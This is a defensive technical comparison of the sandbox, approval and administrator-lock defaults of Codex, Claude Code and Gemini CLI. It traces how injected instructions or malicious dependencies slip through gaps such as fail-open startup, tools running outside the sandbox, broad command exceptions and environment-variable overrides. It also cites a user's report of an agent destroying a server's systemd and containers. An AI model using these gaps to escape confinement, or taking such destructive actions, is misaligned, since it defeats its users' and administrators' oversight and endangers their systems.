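| Writing | Workspace and temporary directories, except protected paths | The same, with a different list of protected paths | Project directory (macOS) |
| Network | Closed | Allowed domains, through a proxy | Open (macOS) |
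| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | A container for the whole process; Google names no mechanism for single tools |
| Native Windows | Restricted tokens, plus a firewall rule in the elevated version | None | Low-integrity labels |
| Missing component | Uses a bundled or weaker substitute, or the command fails | Warns, then runs commands unsandboxed | Google doesn't say |

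The Claude Code column relies partly on two undated settings references. *File System Sandbox*, by brewpirate, gives `false` as the default for `sandbox.enabled`, and PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes what happens when the sandbox can't start.

Codex's starting mode also depends on the folder. For folders under version control, OpenAI recommends the mode in the table. For other folders, it recommends a read-only mode, in which Codex asks before it edits a file or runs a command. Some setups start in read-only mode until the user says the folder is trustworthy.

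"Closed" in the network row applies only to commands. The model can still search the web, but by default its results come from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than from live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to publish a malicious page and have the model read it soon after, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

### Gemini CLI's place among Google's tools

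On 18 June 2026, Gemini CLI stopped serving personal Google accounts, including those with the paid AI Pro and Ultra plans. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* directs those users to the Antigravity products. Companies with Standard or Enterprise licences and anyone with a paid API key can still use Gemini CLI, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

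Google hasn't abandoned Gemini CLI. Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, which covers version 0.64.0 and was last checked on 15 October 2026, mentions weekly releases. The reviewers could use the program with a free API key, but a single task used up the day's allowance for one of the models. They concluded that Google had "simply moved on".

Gemini CLI's defaults may not carry over to its successor, Antigravity CLI. Antigravity CLI is closed source, and the menu of Google's *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* lists separate sandbox and permissions pages for version 1.1.22. The wider Antigravity product initially left its terminal sandbox off by default. According to an early version of its documentation, which DeepakNess quotes, the sandbox used Seatbelt, worked only on macOS and might be turned on by default in a later release.

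### What each sandbox covers

Suppose Sam, the developer from the earlier examples, has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, and hidden instructions in a file lead Claude to add a line to `~/.zshrc`. The kernel blocks the write if Claude uses a shell command. But Claude's built-in editing tool runs in the harness, outside the sandbox, so only Claude Code's permission rules can stop it from making the same change. Hooks and local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox.

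Codex applies its limits to its own file operations as well as to the commands it starts, according to OpenAI. MCP servers remain an exception, but Sam can put one in the sandbox by hand. Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, gives this as an example of what the `codex sandbox` command is for. On a Mac, with a server written in Node.js, the command would look something like this:

```
codex sandbox macos node docs-server.js
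```

Codex also asks for approval before calling any MCP tool that its server labels as destructive. This check relies on the server to label its tools accurately, and a malicious server can omit the label.

With `gemini -s`, Gemini CLI starts its whole process inside the sandbox, so the file tools are under the same limits as the shell. Local MCP servers are too, because the harness starts them as child processes, according to Agent Safehouse. The policy has to be looser, however, since the harness itself needs the network and has to read its own settings and login. In February 2026, Agent Safehouse listed two "closed" profiles without network access, but Google's current list has neither.

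Google's newer option sandboxes individual tools, such as `shell_exec` and `write_file`, but not the interface or the loading of settings. In principle this allows tighter rules for each command. Google's guide explains only how to turn the option off, by setting `security.toolSandboxing` to `false` and restarting. It doesn't give the default or the mechanism used on Linux, so a Linux user can't tell from it whether a missing package would matter. A crude test is to start Gemini CLI in a project and have it run `touch ~/sandbox-test`. If the file appears without a request for extra permission, nothing is confining writes to the project.

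To confine the whole process on Linux, Gemini CLI uses a container, normally through Docker or Podman. gVisor gives stronger isolation, but Gemini CLI uses it only if the user sets `GEMINI_SANDBOX=runsc`. Google says the sandbox can access only the project by default, but Agent Safehouse's list of mounts for version 0.30.0 also includes the home directory and a read-only copy of the user's Google Cloud settings. Running `mount` inside the container lists the installed version's actual mounts.

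### When the sandbox can't start

If a project turns on Claude Code's sandbox but a developer's Linux laptop doesn't have bubblewrap, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands unsandboxed, which engineers call failing open. The effect is limited because Claude Code waives its approval for shell commands only when they run in the sandbox. The unsandboxed commands presumably go back to the ordinary permission checks, which a new installation uses by default. But the developer may not know that the sandbox is off, and nobody reads the warning on an unattended build server.

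With `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` set to `true`, Claude Code refuses to start if the sandbox is unavailable. PromptArmor says the setting is for organisations that need the sandbox as "a hard gate".

Codex does neither. It starts and tries to replace whatever is missing with a substitute, such as its bundled copy of `bwrap` on Linux or the unelevated sandbox on Windows. If no substitute works, the command fails, and Codex may then ask Sam for permission to run the command outside the sandbox.

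Even when a sandbox fails closed, the user can still end up approving one unsandboxed command after another. For containers that block the system calls the sandbox needs, OpenAI advises running Codex inside the container with full access and relying on the container for isolation. That is sensible if the container holds only the project.

For unattended work, refusing to start seems clearly better to me than any substitute.

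 A job that stops is easy to notice, and a missing sandbox isn't.

### Leaving the sandbox for one command

In Codex's default mode, a command that needs the network or a file outside the workspace triggers an approval request, which normally goes to the user. With `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"`, the request goes to a second model instead. This model reviews only actions that already need approval, checking them for data theft, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive effects. It rejects any action it rates as a critical risk, and a high-risk action needs clear authorisation from the user. If the review crashes or times out, the action doesn't run.

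In Claude Code, the model can retry a command outside the sandbox by setting the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, if the user or a classifier approves. The retry then runs with all of the user's permissions, even if the command needed access to only one more directory.

Gemini CLI's sandbox expansion is narrower. When the sandbox blocks a command, or Gemini CLI recognises in advance that a command will need more permissions, it shows the user which directories or network access the command requires. If the user agrees, the command gets those permissions for that run only. Codex has a `request_permissions` prompt, which appears from its name to do something similar.

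A narrow request is easier to judge than a raw command, but it can still look safer than it is. For example, network access seems harmless for `npm install`, but it may be all a malicious install script needs to send out an SSH key.

### Standing exceptions and full access

Users can also decide in advance which commands may run outside the sandbox. In Codex, a rule can allow or forbid commands that start with a given prefix, or require a prompt before they run. Claude Code has a list for this called `excludedCommands`, and an older Anthropic settings page gives `git` and `docker` as sample entries.

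Both of those samples are broad, because Docker can change almost anything on the machine and Git can start other programs. OpenAI's strictest approval policy requires approval before running Git with options that override Git's configuration, since those options can trigger outside programs. An exception for a single Git subcommand is safer than one for all of Git.

Codex's full-access mode, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, has the friendlier alias `--yolo`. It removes the sandbox and the prompts together, and it switches web search to live pages. People who only want fewer interruptions can keep the sandbox:

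```
codex --sandbox workspace-write --ask-for-approval never
```

Codex then works within the limits and doesn't stop to ask for more access. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, an approved command has full access to the system whenever the sandbox is off, with no special mode needed.

In the Codex CLI 0.166.0 bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger says an agent given a simple task wrecked a Linux server, at a cost of more than $10,000. Codex's default sandbox should have prevented this, because on Linux `sudo` fails inside it and commands can't log in to another machine while the network is closed. If the account is accurate, the agent probably acted with an approval, in a full-access mode or through a tool that the sandbox doesn't cover.

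### Administrator locks

An organisation can restrict Codex through a managed file, `requirements.toml`. If the file sets `allowed_permission_profiles`, employees can select only the profiles listed there, so omitting `:danger-full-access` blocks that profile. OpenAI says this restriction also applies to profiles added in future versions. Computers running versions older than 0.138.0 also need the earlier `allowed_sandbox_modes` setting. The `allowed_approvals_reviewers` setting determines whether a model may answer approval requests.

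Claude Code's settings can be in four files: the user's file, two project files, and a managed file that the organisation deploys. To enforce the sandbox, an administrator must set `enabled` and `failIfUnavailable` to `true` in the managed file, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`, which prevents Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox. The administrator must also check `excludedCommands`, because commands on that list can still run outside the sandbox.

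Gemini CLI reads system-wide settings from a protected location (`/etc/gemini-cli/settings.json` on Linux), but this protection looks weaker. Agent Safehouse found that an environment variable, `GEMINI_CLI_SYSTEM_SETTINGS_PATH`, can point the program at a different file. Google also says that `GEMINI_SANDBOX` takes precedence over a settings file and accepts the value `false`. An employee could probably use these variables to turn off a sandbox that the company had turned on, so a company that depends on the sandbox would have to control how Gemini CLI starts.

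### Three commands under the defaults

Codex runs `npm test` in `~/work/app` without asking. If a test fails because it can't start a local server inside the sandbox, Codex may ask to run the whole suite outside it. If the user agrees, every dependency the suite loads runs with the user's permissions.

By default, either Claude Code's classifier or Sam decides whether the command may run. Once the command is approved, the operating system imposes no further limits, so a malicious dependency can edit `~/.zshrc` and send out the SSH key. With the sandbox on, the tests run without a prompt.

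An unsandboxed Gemini CLI leaves the same opening. On a Mac, `gemini -s` protects `~/.zshrc` but not the key.

**Installing a package.** Codex can't reach the npm registry, so it asks. Approving `npm install` to run outside the sandbox is the quick answer, but the package's install scripts then run there too. Sam can open a smaller gap in Codex's settings:

```
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true
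writable_roots = ["/home/sam/.npm"]

[features.network_proxy]
enabled = true
domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow" }
```

The first part opens the network and lets npm write to its cache. The second sends the traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to the registry. Without the second part, commands can contact any server. The proxy has no effect unless `network_access` is enabled, because the network otherwise stays closed.

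Claude Code runs the installation without a sandbox by default. With the sandbox on, it asks whether to allow access to the registry's domain, and npm may also fail because its cache is outside the workspace. Claude can then propose retrying the command outside the sandbox, which Sam can avoid by making `~/.npm` writable.

Google gives `npm install` as an example of a command for which Gemini CLI requests extra permissions in advance. Agent Safehouse found that the February version of Gemini CLI removes environment variables with names containing words such as `TOKEN` or `SECRET` before it runs a shell command. This protects secrets even without a sandbox, but it may break installs from a private registry because npm can't log in with `NPM_TOKEN`.

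Codex has to ask for approval to make a commit, because `.git` is read-only in its sandbox. A standing rule that allows `git commit` removes the prompt. But many projects have a commit hook that runs their linter or tests, which the agent can edit. The rule would then let code that the agent has just written run unsandboxed, without anyone seeing a prompt.

The same commit works in Claude Code's sandbox. It should also work under Gemini CLI's default Mac profile, because `.git` is in the project and Google mentions no exception for it. If so, a hostile command could presumably plant a Git hook there. In a container, the commit may fail because Git can't find Sam's name and email address.

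### The reasons for the defaults, and the objections

OpenAI keeps the sandbox on mainly to reduce approval fatigue. It also argues that the sandbox lets users rely on enforced limits and not only on the agent's intentions. The Japanese edition of Bolin's article, *Codex サンドボックスの内部* (2026), describes this approach as defence in depth, with the model's training as the foundation and the sandbox as a further layer.

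The weak point is that everyday work often needs access that the sandbox blocks. Under Codex's defaults, for example, installing packages and committing both trigger approval prompts. If developers approve these prompts by reflex, they recreate the problem the sandbox was meant to solve.

The most likely reason to leave Claude Code's sandbox off is that it breaks some tools. kai_kou's *Claude Code v2.1.216で「書き込みは自由・通信だけ制限」が可能になった* describes `kubectl`, `terraform` and in-house scripts stopping because they write outside the working directory. Turning the sandbox off fixes this but also removes the network limits. Since version 2.1.216, users have been able to lift the file limits and keep the network limits.

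In Anthropic's study, few paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, which is a good reason not to rely on approvals alone. The classifier did far better, but when the sandbox is off, any command it misses runs with all of the user's permissions. A better classifier doesn't make the sandbox redundant, because the two catch different mistakes.

Google says tool-level sandboxing fits better with the local environment. It advises users to choose the most restrictive profile that allows their work, yet its default, `permissive-open`, is among the least restrictive. This default makes failures less likely, but users have to choose a safer profile themselves, and they may never read the guide.

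Switching a sandbox on for everyone has its own risk, which is that people switch it off. DeepakNess tried the one in Antigravity and kept seeing a request to run this command:

```
sudo chown -R 501:20 "/Users/deepak/.npm"
```

npm suggests this when it can't write to its cache and suspects that the files belong to the wrong user. Here the sandbox was probably blocking the write, in which case changing the owner would have achieved nothing. DeepakNess called the feature "annoying as hell" and turned it off.
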